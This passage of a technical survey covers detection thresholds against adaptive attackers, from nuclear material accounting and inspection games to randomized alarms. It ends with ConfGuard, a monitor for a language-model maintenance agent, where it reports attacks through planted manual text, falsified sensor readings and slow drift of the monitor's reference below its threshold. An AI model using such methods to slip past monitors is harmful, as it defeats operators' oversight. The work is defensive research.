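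The solution fails if Σ**1** has a negative entry, since nobody can divert a negative amount. With two periods, this happens when one balance is much more precise than the other and their errors are strongly negatively correlated. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) examines this two-period case and finds an equilibrium in which the diverter takes everything in the less precise period and the inspector no longer uses the plain total.

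### Twelve monthly balances

If twelve monthly balances have independent standard errors of 1 kg each, their total has a standard error of √12, or 3.46 kg, and the alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.70 kg. Theft is hardest to detect when the diverter takes an equal amount every month. If the diverter takes 8 kg in all, the probability of detection is Φ(8/3.46 − 1.645) = Φ(0.66), or about 0.75. For a 95% chance of detection, the total taken has to be 3.29 × 3.46, or about 11.4 kg.

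The inspector could instead test each month separately. To keep the false-alarm probability at 5% for the year, each month's threshold has to be 2.63 kg. The two approaches compare as follows for a theft of 8 kg:

| How the diverter takes 8 kg | Caught by monthly tests | Caught by the test on the total |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 2 kg in each of four months | 72% | 75% |
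| 0.67 kg in every month | 26% | 75% |

The monthly tests are stateless alarms, so they can miss small removals that add up to a large loss. The test on the total is somewhat less sensitive to abrupt diversion, but spreading out the removals cannot lower its guaranteed probability of detecting a given total loss.

If the errors are independent, removing a total of 3.29√n kg carries a 95% chance of detection. A diverter who took four years instead of one could remove twice as much in total at the same risk, but only half as much per month. The total grows with the square root of time, as it does in the covert attacks that have no end date.

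### What cancels in the total

Real balances are not independent, because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. If inspectors measure the inventory at the end of March 2 kg too high, the March balance comes out 2 kg too low and the April balance 2 kg too high. In the total, the two errors cancel. Every inventory except the first and the last drops out in this way:

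total = first inventory + all inputs − all outputs − last inventory.

Over 60 five-day periods in the model plant, random errors alone would give the total a standard error of 23.8 kg if the balances were independent. It is only 6.0 kg because the errors in all the inventories except the first and last cancel. This also changes the diverter's best way to spread the theft. With random errors alone, the formula puts about 14% in the first period, 14% in the last and little more than 1% in each of the others.

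The formula also implies that taking inventory more often does not raise the detection probability that an inspector can guarantee against a given theft, because the best test ignores the intermediate inventories. Inspectors had hoped that more frequent inventories would help.

Calibration errors accumulate, because an instrument that reads 1% high does so for every batch until someone recalibrates it. The model plant takes in about 15 tonnes of plutonium over the 60 periods, so a 1% error adds up to 150 kg. Avenhaus and colleagues put the standard error of the total at 154 kg without recalibration and 20.8 kg with recalibration after every period. A diverter could therefore take about 500 kg in the first case, and about 68 kg in the second, before the chance of detection reached 95%.

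If a calibration error persists, the amount a diverter can hide grows in proportion to the number of periods rather than to its square root. Random errors partly cancel when balances are added up, but a constant error accumulates just as a constant theft does. Better calibration would therefore help the inspector far more than a better test, although even the recalibrated plant could lose 8 kg with only about a 10% chance that the test on the total would detect it.

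### The cost of waiting for the total

The test on the total can't be run until the last period ends. If a diverter takes 8 kg in January, the inspector finds out in December at the earliest, which may be too late to prevent the material from being used. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a direct conflict between detecting a diversion with high probability, which requires testing as late as possible, and detecting it early, which requires closing the books and testing often.

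Near-real-time accounting was meant to provide some of both. It replaces a few widely spaced inventories with frequent ones, such as every five working days, and applies a sequential test to the resulting series of balances. An international workshop at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre discussed such tests from 1980 to 1982, and the 1985 study compared the most promising ones on the model plant. Each test had a false-alarm probability of 5% over 60 periods, with no recalibration of the instruments.

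The simplest sequential test checks the running total after every period. Because each check uses part of the allowed 5% false-alarm probability, the thresholds have to be higher than for a single test at the end. For a theft of 500 kg, spread over the periods in the way that is hardest to detect, this lowers the detection probability from 94.5% to 90.3%. Inspectors could recover the difference by saving the whole 5% for the last check, but then no alarm could be raised before the end.

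Page's test, also called CUSUM, was another candidate because its reset at zero keeps early negative errors from masking a later theft. Avenhaus and colleagues set its allowance κ to zero, which suits small, steady losses. The test then detected the same 500 kg theft with a probability of 94.4%, almost as high as the best possible test, and it can raise an alarm before the end.

They also ran CUSUM on corrected balances. The correction subtracts from each balance the part that is predictable from earlier balances. The corrected balances are independent and have smaller errors. If the instruments are out of calibration, the error shows up in the early balances, and the correction removes its effect from the later ones.

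| Theft over 60 periods | Best test if the inspector knew the pattern | CUSUM on plain balances | CUSUM on corrected balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 11–50 | 99.9% | 9.4% | 95.7% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 99.9% | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg, hardest spread | 9.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg, hardest spread | 94.5% | 94.4% | 26.4% |

In this plant, the theft that is hardest to detect takes almost the same amount in every period. The corrected test nearly always detects the loss of 50 kg if the diverter starts late and stops early. If the diverter instead takes the 50 kg evenly from the first period to the last, the detection rate is little higher than the false-alarm rate. A constant theft looks like the error from a miscalibrated instrument, so the correction removes it along with the real calibration error.

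When the diverter took 50 kg over the first 40 periods and then stopped, the corrected test raised an alarm in period 50 on average. It missed the theft while it was happening and reacted to the change when it ended.

Since neither version of CUSUM covers both kinds of diversion, Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests, one on the cumulative sum of the plain balances and one on the corrected balances. They warn against running every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms. With two tests, the inspector can give each half of the 5% false-alarm allowance. In the monthly example, this modestly lowers the chance that the test on the total detects a diversion of 8 kg, from 75% to 64%.

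The second test hardly improves the worst case, because a diverter can still spread the removals evenly across all the periods. But it rules out most other schedules. To get the full amount, the diverter has to start when the accounting begins and take material at a steady rate until the end.

The corrected test also depends on knowing the covariance matrix exactly, and the 1985 study does not establish how well it works when the matrix is wrong. Inspectors at the time had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm.

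### Whether to divert at all

The discussion so far assumes that the diverter has already decided to steal. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, also model whether stealing is worth the risk. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms-control studies in the 1960s to later work on auditing and environmental monitoring. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter violations and, if one happens, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

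Avenhaus and Zamir split the problem in two. One game settles how to divert and how to test for a given false-alarm probability α, and its solution is the pair derived above. The other settles whether to divert, and which α to use. Suppose an undetected diversion is worth 1 to the operator, being caught costs b, and a false alarm costs h. Diversion then doesn't pay if the probability of detection is at least

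(1 + hα) / (1 + b).

If a thief would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, and false alarms do the operator almost no harm, a detection probability of one half is enough to deter the theft. In the monthly example, the inspector can reach that probability for a theft of 8 kg by setting the alarm threshold at 8 kg, which lowers the false-alarm probability from 5% to about 1%. A harsher penalty allows a higher threshold. The right false-alarm probability therefore depends on what each side stands to lose, and need not be the usual 5%.

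If the inspector and the operator choose at the same time, the game has no equilibrium in which the operator always obeys the rules. An inspector who was sure of the operator's honesty would never raise an alarm, since every alarm would be false, and the operator could then steal safely. The inspector can avoid this by choosing a test first and announcing it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies this arrangement, which several international safeguards systems use. Under reasonable assumptions, at least when timing doesn't matter, the operator's best response to the announced test is to obey the rules.

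In the earlier cases, an attacker's knowledge of the threshold only helped the attacker. Here it also helps the inspector, provided the announced test is good enough to make diversion a bad bet and the operator has something to lose. (The inspector can announce a randomized rule too.)

Avenhaus and Okada also show that if the game has a fixed end and the time of detection doesn't matter, the inspector needs only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed diversion to judge an alarm. If the game goes on indefinitely and both sides discount later gains and losses, the inspector can instead use the detection delay and the average time between false alarms, the two measures used for CUSUM.

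Avenhaus and Zamir analysed a two-period game in which early detection matters because the inspector loses more if the diverter has already taken a large share in the first period. The diverter sees the first balance and can then abandon the theft. The equations were too complex to solve by hand, so they found equilibria numerically, assuming that the diverter considers only one plan besides honesty.

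When early detection hardly mattered, the diverter took almost exactly half in each period, and the inspector relied on the total. In one set of examples, making the penalty for late detection twelve times larger halved the threshold for an alarm after the first period, and the diverter cut the first theft to 30% of the total. The drawback for the inspector was mainly more false alarms, whose probability rose from 15% to 20%, while the probability of missing a diversion stayed near 45%. The diverter never used the option to abandon the theft.

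All of these calculations assume that the plant's records have not been falsified, but the operator who keeps them might be the one stealing. *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)* (Avenhaus, 1981) describes a procedure with two tests. Inspectors first compare the operator's figures with their own independent measurements. They then use the operator's figures to calculate the balance only if the differences are small enough. A diverter can therefore hide part of a theft in falsified records and part in the material unaccounted for, but has to stay below the threshold of both tests.

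## Random thresholds and threshold games

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold knows exactly how much it can do without setting off the alarm. An operator can remove some of that knowledge by choosing a new threshold at random, say every morning, so that an attack that was safe yesterday may be detected today. Security researchers call this a moving target defence, which changes a system's settings so that the attacker can't rely on what it has learned about them.

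When the threshold is random, the attacker has to choose between a small attack that every possible threshold lets through and a larger one that only some let through. The choice depends on what the attacker loses if the alarm goes off. Randomizing doesn't make the alarm better at telling attacks from noise, because at each moment it still has one threshold, with the false alarms and undetected harm that go with it.

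### A game with two settings

Suppose the alarm has a strict setting, which lets 1 unit of harm through each day, and a loose setting, which lets 3 through. An attacker who tries for 3 on a strict day sets off the alarm, gets nothing and pays a cost C. If the defender uses the strict setting with probability p, trying for 3 is worth on average

3(1 − p) − Cp = 3 − (3 + C)p.

Taking 1 is always safe, so the attacker stays at 1 if

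p ≥ 2 / (3 + C).

With C = 7, using the strict setting one day in five is enough to make the attacker behave every day as if it were in force. With C = 0, a caught attacker loses only that day's gain, so the defender needs the strict setting two days in three for the same effect.

An attacker may also keep what it has taken by the time the alarm fires. Trying for 3 is then worth 3 − Cp, so p has to be at least 2/C to keep the attacker at 1. With C = 7, that is 29% of days. If C is below 2, even certain detection won't stop the attacker from trying for 3.

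The strict setting causes more false alarms, so the defender wants to use it as little as possible. Suppose these alarms cost an extra 1.5 per strict day, and C is 0. If the setting is always strict, the attacker takes 1 and the defender loses 2.5 a day. If it is always loose, the defender loses 3 a day. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. Here the defender uses the strict setting two days in three and the attacker tries for 3 on half the days, which costs the defender 2 a day.

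A Stackelberg solution assumes that one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. If the defender announces that two days in three will be strict, the attacker has no reason to gamble, and the defender's loss is again 2. With C = 7, the attacker still gambles half the time in the Nash equilibrium, since otherwise the defender would stop using the strict setting, and the loss stays at 2. The defender can cut this loss to about 1.3 by committing to slightly more than one strict day in five. As with an announced inspection rule, telling the attacker the odds helps the defender if the attacker has something to lose.

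### Whether the attacker can see the current setting

Anand and colleagues asked when random switching reduces the harm that silent attacks can do. They used the impact metric from the water-treatment study, a curve of the largest undetected deviation against the mean time between false alarms. If this curve is concave, a straight line between any two of its points lies below it, so switching between two settings allows less deviation on average than a fixed setting whose mean time between false alarms is the average of theirs.

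For a chi-squared alarm, the deviation is proportional to the square root of the limit. Their general theorem guarantees concavity only if the limit is at most m − 2, where m is the number of sensors. Normal scores average m, so an alarm with such a low limit would fire on more than half of all normal steps. For even m, they also derive an exact condition, which held at every value they checked.

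Their counterexample has a single sensor and measures harm as the square of the deviation. The curve bends the other way when false alarms are less than about 1.7 steps apart, and switching evenly between settings of 1.1 and 1.7 steps allows 14% more harm than a fixed setting of 1.4. Nobody would use an alarm in this range, because it would fire on most normal steps. The exception also disappears if harm is measured as the deviation itself.

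For CUSUM with a fixed κ and one sensor, they prove concavity assuming that the impact rises linearly with h, which they checked numerically on one simulated plant. If κ instead rises in proportion to h, the curve is concave when κ exceeds the standard deviation σ of the residual and κh exceeds σ².

In the earlier stream of scores, a silent attacker could total h + nκ over n steps, so the harm does rise linearly with h. But randomizing h alone doesn't stop an attacker who scores exactly κ at every step, while randomizing κ can. For example, the operator could sometimes replace κ = 0.5 and h = 5 with κ = 0.25 and h = 8.5, which gives about the same rate of false alarms. Under the replacement settings, a constant score of 0.5 sets off the alarm after 35 steps.

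The benefit that Anand and colleagues find depends on how they average false alarms and on what the attacker knows. For example, a chi-squared alarm with two sensors has a threshold of 2 log τ when false alarms come τ steps apart on average. Suppose the operator chooses between τ = 10 and τ = 1,000 with equal probability at each step. Anand and colleagues would average the two times and compare this alarm with a fixed one at τ = 505. But the chance of a false alarm is 10% on half the steps and 0.1% on the other half, so the switching alarm fires on about 5% of normal steps, or once in 20.

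They also average the worst attacks against the two settings. Their model assumes that the attacker knows the detector's threshold, and the average is correct only if this includes knowing which setting is in use at each step. An attacker who doesn't know this and must avoid every alarm has to stay within the stricter setting all the time.

| Alarm | False alarms | Largest silent residual, average per step |
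|---|---|---|
| Fixed, τ = 505 | 0.2% of steps | 3.53 |
| Switching, attacker sees the setting | 5% of steps | 2.93 |
| Fixed, τ = 19.8 | 5% of steps | 2.44 |
| Switching, attacker doesn't see the setting | 5% of steps | 2.15 |

At the same rate of false alarms, switching helps an attacker who can see the current setting and hinders one who can't. The same reversal occurs with CUSUM, because h grows roughly with the logarithm of γ. Randomizing is therefore useful mainly because it keeps the attacker from knowing the current setting, and the concavity result gives an operator little further reason to do it.

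### A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who knows the plant, the possible thresholds and the detector's internal state, but not which threshold is in use. The defender draws a threshold at the start of each period, independently of earlier draws, and the attacker completes its attack before the next draw. The detector sits outside the control loop, so changing its threshold doesn't disturb the plant or show up in the sensor data.

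The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, but it has a list of possible targets and a probability for each, perhaps from a risk assessment. The list can include the possibility that there is no attacker. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the defender's odds give it the best average result over this list, while each kind of attacker responds as well as it can to those odds. False alarms and harm both count as losses for the defender. An attacker who sets off the alarm gets nothing but faces no further penalty, as with C = 0 in the small game.

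The defender should always use the loosest threshold if moving to it from the second-loosest reduces the harm from false alarms by more than the expected harm of the largest attack the loosest allows. Otherwise, an equilibrium with random thresholds exists.

Let H be the harm that the strictest setting in use lets through. If the defender knows the target, it can choose the odds of each setting so that an attack doing a larger harm H′ goes undetected with probability H/H′. The larger attack then has an average payoff of H, so the attacker gains nothing by gambling. If the strict setting lets through a harm of 1 and the loose setting a harm of 3, the defender uses the loose setting one day in three, as before.

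Umsonst and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, where the attacker could aim at any one tank. The detector was a chi-squared alarm on two sensors, and harm was the square of the deviation in the water level. Harm is then proportional to the logarithm of the time between false alarms, which explains the pattern in the odds:

| Average steps between false alarms | Relative harm let through | Odds, all tanks equally likely | Odds, tanks 1 and 2 much likelier |
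|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 25% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 50% | 33% |

Attacks on tanks 1 and 2 do more harm, so the defender uses stricter settings when it expects them. In both cases the loosest setting is still among the most frequent, but the attacker's average payoff is a half or a third of what a fixed alarm at that setting would allow. Across all settings, false alarms occur about once in 3,750 steps when the tanks are equally likely to be attacked and once in 285 when they are not. Fixed thresholds with the same false alarm rates would allow relative harms of 3.57 and 2.45 instead of 3 and 2, so randomizing reduces the harm by 16% and 19%.

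In a version with a single known target, the attacker 96% of the time chose one of the two smallest attacks worth making. It almost never relied on the defender using the loosest setting, although the defender did so a third of the time.

The example isn't a hard test of uncertainty about the attacker's aim. Raising the threshold increases the harm to all four tanks in the same proportion, so once the defender has settled on the strictest setting to use, the best odds for choosing among thresholds are the same whichever tank is the target. The defender would face a conflict between protecting different targets if attacks on one became dangerous only above a certain threshold while another was vulnerable at any threshold.

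### Thresholds on what the attacker gains

An alarm needs a score as well as a threshold. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, ask which classification rules a defender should choose from when the attacker adapts. The defender sees a pattern of behaviour, which may come from an attacker or an ordinary user, and decides whether to flag it. In their game, a flagged attacker keeps its reward but loses a fixed amount, which the defender gains.

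They find that the defender usually has to randomize. If the rule were fixed, the attacker would choose the most rewarding pattern it allowed, and the defender would then want to change the rule. They also prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. The defender can rank patterns by how much an attacker would gain from them instead of how unusual they look. With V possible patterns, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 2^V to V + 1.

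The odds follow from the attacker's indifference. If two patterns bring rewards of r and r′, and both may be worth using, the chance of detection has to differ by

(r′ − r) / cost of detection.

Suppose attack patterns are worth 1, 2 or 3 to the attacker, who loses 7 if detected. The defender can flag all patterns worth 2 or more with probability 1/7, only those worth 3 with probability 1/7, and nothing with probability 5/7. The detection probabilities are then 0, 1/7 and 2/7, so the attacker expects a net gain of 1 from each pattern.

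The attacker's best strategy is mostly to copy ordinary users, but only within the most rewarding patterns. The attacker uses each of these patterns in proportion to how often ordinary users produce it, so that the defender gains nothing by flagging one more readily than another.

A pattern can be a whole sequence of actions. If the attacker's reward depends only on how often it hits each target, every ordering of the same hits has the same chance of detection, and the attacker gains nothing by spacing them differently. The rule then resembles the test on total losses in nuclear accounting, with a random threshold. But the rule is applied only once, to a complete sequence, so the harm may already have happened.

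Dritsoula and colleagues explain where their assumptions fail. They assume that an attacker gains even from a detected attack, which doesn't fit spam, because a spammer gets nothing from an email that the filter blocks. The assumption suits a malicious app better, because the app may earn money before the store removes it. They also assume that the penalty for detection is the same for every attack, but in tax fraud the fine usually depends on the amount.

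### Thresholds that follow the time of day

A threshold can also change on a schedule that the attacker knows. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) makes the alarm more sensitive when an attack would do more damage. In its example, an attacker falsifies pressure readings in a water network, and each hour's damage is proportional to water demand. The attacker picks a starting hour and continues until the alarm fires.

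This is a Stackelberg game. The defender chooses thresholds to minimize the combined losses from false alarms, threshold changes and the attacker's best response. The algorithm sets a cap on damage, then finds the threshold schedule that keeps the damage from every possible attack below that cap with the smallest losses from false alarms and threshold changes. It repeats this for every cap that could affect the result.

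With a cost of 8 per false alarm, the best fixed threshold detects attacks after six hours. The worst attack starts in hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and the defender's total loss is 182. When each change of threshold costs 10, the best schedule sets the detection delay at 23 hours until late morning, 1 hour around midday and 3 hours after that. An attack that starts in the morning sets off the alarm when the threshold drops at hour 12. The worst attack under this schedule does 39 units of damage, and the total loss falls by about a quarter, to 139.

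In this example, the schedule's saving comes from reduced damage, although Ghafouri and colleagues present it mainly as a way to reduce false alarms in quiet hours. The number of false alarms hardly changes. If the schedule contains two changes, as the published delays suggest, the schedule and a fixed threshold both raise about ten a day. The saving disappears when changing the threshold costs 45 or more, because the best schedule is then a fixed threshold.

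The attacker in this game can choose when to start but can't make the attack weaker. Each threshold has a fixed detection delay, whatever the attacker does. The results therefore show the value of matching sensitivity to possible damage, but they don't measure how well a threshold schedule would limit an attacker who adjusts the size of each step.

The harm may also continue after the alarm. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, study an attacker who changes the timing of traffic lights. The operator first sets the false-alarm rate of the detector at each intersection, and the attacker then compromises a limited number of signals. After detection, the operator retimes the other signals to ease congestion. Regaining control of the compromised signals may require sending someone to each intersection, so the attacker's gain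 includes the congestion that remains in the meantime. A slow alarm is less of a concern for an operator who can limit this later congestion. Laszka and colleagues show that the best strategies are hard to compute, so they use approximate search.

### Probing, false alarms and guessed payoffs

An attacker who probes repeatedly will eventually learn how often the defender uses each setting. In Umsonst and colleagues' model, this adds nothing if each draw is independent, because the attacker already knows enough to work out the odds, and these hold every attack to at most the same average payoff. Umsonst and colleagues nevertheless suggest that watching the switching pattern could increase the attacker's payoff. Observation can help if the defender follows a pattern, such as never using the strict setting twice in a row, because the attacker can use it to predict the next draw.

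Learning the current setting helps the attacker. If two days in three are strict in the small game, an attacker who finds out the setting each morning can take 1 on strict days and 3 on loose ones, an average of 1.67 instead of 1. The attacker might find out by taking one large step and continuing if nothing happens. This test risks little if an alarm only blocks the step, but a lot if it leads the operator to find and remove the attacker. The defender therefore has to redraw the setting often enough, or respond to alarms firmly enough, that the attacker can't expect to gain by testing.

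*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes attackers who don't reliably know how the defender behaves, because deception or changing settings have disrupted their reconnaissance. This favours the defender, but an operator can't count on it against an intruder who has watched the system for months.

False alarms can reveal a strict period too. When the defender in the four-tank example expects attacks on tanks 1 and 2, its strictest setting gives a false alarm every 100 steps (50 seconds). The defender uses this setting in a third of the periods, and those periods produce about 95% of all false alarms. An attacker who sees staff responding to alarms could recognise a strict period within minutes and keep its attack small. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously in these periods, which would remove the attacker's reason to keep its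 attack small.

The payoffs are harder to justify, because the defender has to guess them. Suppose the defender believes that C is 7 and uses the strict setting on slightly more than one day in five. If C is really 5, the attacker gains about 1.4 on average by trying for 3, which is better than taking 1. The average harm then rises from 1 to about 2.4 a day. Using the strict setting one day in four would have prevented this. A small shortfall in strict days can more than double the harm, while an extra strict day adds only a few false alarms, so a defender who is unsure of the payoffs should use the strict setting more often than the formula requires.

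Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best result the defender can guarantee, whatever the attacker does. But this guarantee assumes that the defender has correctly estimated the attacker's rewards and the cost of detection, so it doesn't protect against a wrong estimate of how much harm each attack does.

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Stackelberg solutions also become computationally demanding in repeated games with many targets, and proposes a simpler family of strategies that, in the best case, can match them. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) instead trains a detector against an attacker that adapts to it, with a fixed penalty for each false alarm. The detector learns from the history of travel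 times, so it can respond to gradual attacks as well as sudden ones. Both approaches make larger games easier to solve, but the defender must still quantify what the attacker wants.

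## A maintenance agent checked against the physics of its machine

A language-model agent can schedule repairs for a fleet of engines. It reads recent sensor data, looks up the procedure in a manual, and issues a work order or refers the case to a human planner. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) adds a monitor that checks whether such an agent's estimate of an engine's condition is physically possible.

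The agent relies on a neural network that predicts how many cycles (runs, such as flights) an engine has left. Each prediction uses a 30-cycle window of sensor data and comes with an interval of about 28 cycles on either side. An attacker can plant text in the manual or slightly alter the sensor readings. The attacker may want to cause a needless repair on a healthy engine, which the researchers price at $200, or suppress a warning on a failing one, which can cost $50,000.

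### Two checks around the agent

After the agent decides, a validator compares the decision's urgency with a fixed policy based on the interval. The policy allows immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. In one example, a planted service bulletin leads the agent to order the immediate replacement of an engine with 42 to 98 cycles left. The policy calls for an inspection, so the validator rejects the order and lets the agent try once more.

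In tests with the open model Qwen3-14B, planted text of this kind succeeded 29% of the time against a defensive prompt and never against the validator. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the validator's result follows from their definitions, because such an attack counts as successful only if it changes the urgency, and the validator rejects every such change. Text aimed at something else, such as a part number, still succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard, compared with 18% without it.

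The validator can't detect false sensor readings, because it applies the policy to an interval that those readings have already corrupted. On its own, it raised the success rate of a sensor attack from 54% to 88%. Without it, the agent had often hedged by ordering an inspection, but the validator made it follow the policy instead. With both of ConfGuard's checks in place, the rate was 12%. Protection against sensor attacks therefore depends on the other check, which tests each prediction before the agent sees it.

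### An engine's life as a clock

The researchers first tried a fixed range, which rejects a prediction if too much of its interval lies below zero. This check can't catch suppression, because raising a failing engine's predicted life moves the interval away from zero.

ConfGuard instead uses a rule that holds for every engine. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle each time the engine runs. An engine with 80 cycles left can't have 100 or 40 left after the next run. The researchers cap remaining life at 125 cycles, so a healthy engine may stay at 125 for a long time before the number starts to fall.

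The monitor keeps the last 30 predictions it admitted for an engine and subtracts from each the cycles that have passed since it was made, so a prediction of 80 made ten cycles ago becomes 70. The median of these values is the first reference. A second reference, used to catch predictions that are too high, leaves entries near the cap unchanged because the engine may still be near the cap. The score is the largest of three amounts, measured in cycles: how far the new prediction falls below the first reference, how far it rises above the second, and how far its interval extends below zero. This score plays the same role as the residual from a plant model. If it exceeds a threshold, the monitor sends the case to a human and leaves the prediction out of the history.

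### Calibration over whole histories

People switch off monitors that alert them too often, so the operator needs to limit ConfGuard's false alarms. The usual method is to collect scores from clean windows and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. With this threshold and a history of five predictions, the monitor escalated 14% of clean test windows.

The method fails for two reasons. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor's decisions also affect later scores. If it rejects a prediction that reflects a real change, the reference stays out of date and the monitor may reject the next predictions too. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar problem in a robot controller that replans more often when it is uncertain. Uncertain moments are then more common than in the calibration data, so the guaranteed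 false-alarm rate no longer applies.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole engine histories. They multiply the original thresholds by a factor λ, run the complete monitor on each of m clean histories, and record the share of windows it escalates, L₁ to L_m. For a 5% target, they choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁ + … + L_m + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

Proposition 1 states that the monitor will then escalate at most 5% of a new clean engine's windows on average. This requires the engines to be exchangeable, meaning the new engine could equally well have been any of those in the calibration set. The windows within an engine's history can depend on each other in any way.

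The proof uses a theorem from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The extra 1 in the formula covers the worst case, in which the monitor escalates every window of the new engine. If the average share of windows escalated across all m + 1 engines is at most 5% even then, and the new engine is equally likely to be any of them, its expected share is also at most 5%.

The extra 1 is also why a 5% target needs at least 19 clean histories. Even if the monitor escalates nothing during calibration, the left side is 1/(m + 1), which is above 5% until m reaches 19. With 19 histories, the monitor can't escalate any windows during calibration, and with 50 it can escalate about 3.1% of them on average. A 1% target needs 99 histories. If there are fewer histories than the target needs, the formula sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never escalates.

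The proof also requires L to fall as the threshold rises. That isn't always true here, because admitting one more prediction changes every later reference. The researchers therefore use the largest value of L at the chosen threshold or any higher one. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the uncorrected method can also be reliable if there are enough calibration histories for the number of thresholds tried.

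Other robotics work calibrates in the same way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the highest score from each run of a two-armed robot, because whole runs can be exchangeable even when their time steps are not. *ENCP* (2026) does the same for robots that follow spoken or written directions, and its threshold also becomes infinite when there are too few runs.

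The 5% bound is an average over engines, so the monitor may escalate far more often on a particular engine. The bound also assumes that conditions haven't changed since calibration. In simulations where conditions had changed, the escalation rate still averaged 4.0%, but it reached 6.1% in one of ten repetitions.

### One false reading against a clean history

The main test used 10,196 windows from 100 engines in C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated jet-engine dataset. The attacker knows all the thresholds, stays below them, and can shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles. It attacks a single window after an honest history. Because the monitor admits every prediction within one continuous range, the researchers could calculate the attacker's best move exactly.

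| Monitor | Clean windows escalated | Healthy windows open to a needless repair | Failing windows open to suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| Clock, last 5 predictions | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Clock, last 10 predictions | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Clock, last 30 predictions | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0% |

The fixed range escalates much less often than the clock, which makes the comparison uneven. The clock still did better on ten other engines, where both monitors escalated about 4.5% of clean windows. The attacker could cause a needless repair on 62.6% of healthy windows under the fixed range and 8.2% under the clock.

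A detector that measures how unusual a sensor window looks caught every instance of one fixed attack. When the attacker re-optimised the false readings to stay below its threshold, the attack caused a needless repair on 50.4% of the healthy windows tested. Checking predictions against the clock limits how far an undetected attack can move them, whereas the first detector's score has no fixed relation to remaining life.

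The clock did less well on noisier data. It reduced suppression from 80.8% to 9.9% on simulated engines with six operating conditions, and from 50% to 18.3% on data from a metro train's air compressor. The compressor dataset contains only two failure histories, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. The monitor escalated 7.5% of clean windows in that dataset.

### Dragging the reference

A persistent attacker can change the reference itself. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on full engine histories, with attacks that ran from when the engine started to wear until the end. An attacker who ignored the monitor triggered an escalation before the first harmful decision on every engine, and caused needless repairs on 13.8% of healthy windows. An attacker who stayed below the threshold in every window was never caught before doing harm, and caused needless repairs on 63.8% of them. This second attacker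 could choose any prediction that false readings could produce and make a new plan for every window, so a real attacker would probably do less harm.

Each small step passes the test and enters the history, which lowers the reference for the next step. The researchers calculate that an attacker starting from the 125-cycle cap needs at least

(125 − 25 − 27.89) / (threshold + 1) ≈ 3.4 windows

to cause a needless repair. This implies a threshold of about 20 cycles. The formula assumes that the agent orders maintenance when the lower end of the interval falls below 25 cycles, which happens when the prediction falls below 53. The policy printed in the paper requires the upper end to fall below 25, but the monitor would reject any prediction that low. The experiments therefore probably used the rule in the formula.

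The drift takes longer than this minimum if the history is long, because the reference is a median and moves little until the attacker's values make up half of the history. For an engine that has stayed at 125 cycles, the drift takes about 17 windows under the published rules with a history of 30 predictions, and 10 with a history of five. This fits the test results, in which the success rate rose from 63.8% with 30 predictions to 84.8% with ten and 86.8% with five.

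Escalating more often helps little. With a history of five, raising the target from 5% to 20% lowered the attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5% and raised clean escalations from 3.0% to 16.5%.

The clock didn't reduce persistent suppression, which succeeded on 22.1% of failing windows under every monitor and with no monitor. The neural network limited the success rate because false readings could typically raise its predictions by only 8.8 cycles, though they could lower them by 67. The 0% in the table applies only to a single attack when the earlier readings had not been falsified.

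The researchers also tried updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles, which reduced needless repairs from 63.8% to 48%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, needless repairs were at 65.5%, because the older reference no longer matched the engine and the monitor needed a wider error margin. The researchers suggest treating a long run of downward steps as a warning. A CUSUM on the scores could detect such a run, since a drifting attacker keeps the score near the threshold for many windows in a row. The attacker could respond by holding the score at κ, which would still move the reference, but more slowly.

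### Why a learned baseline can be moved

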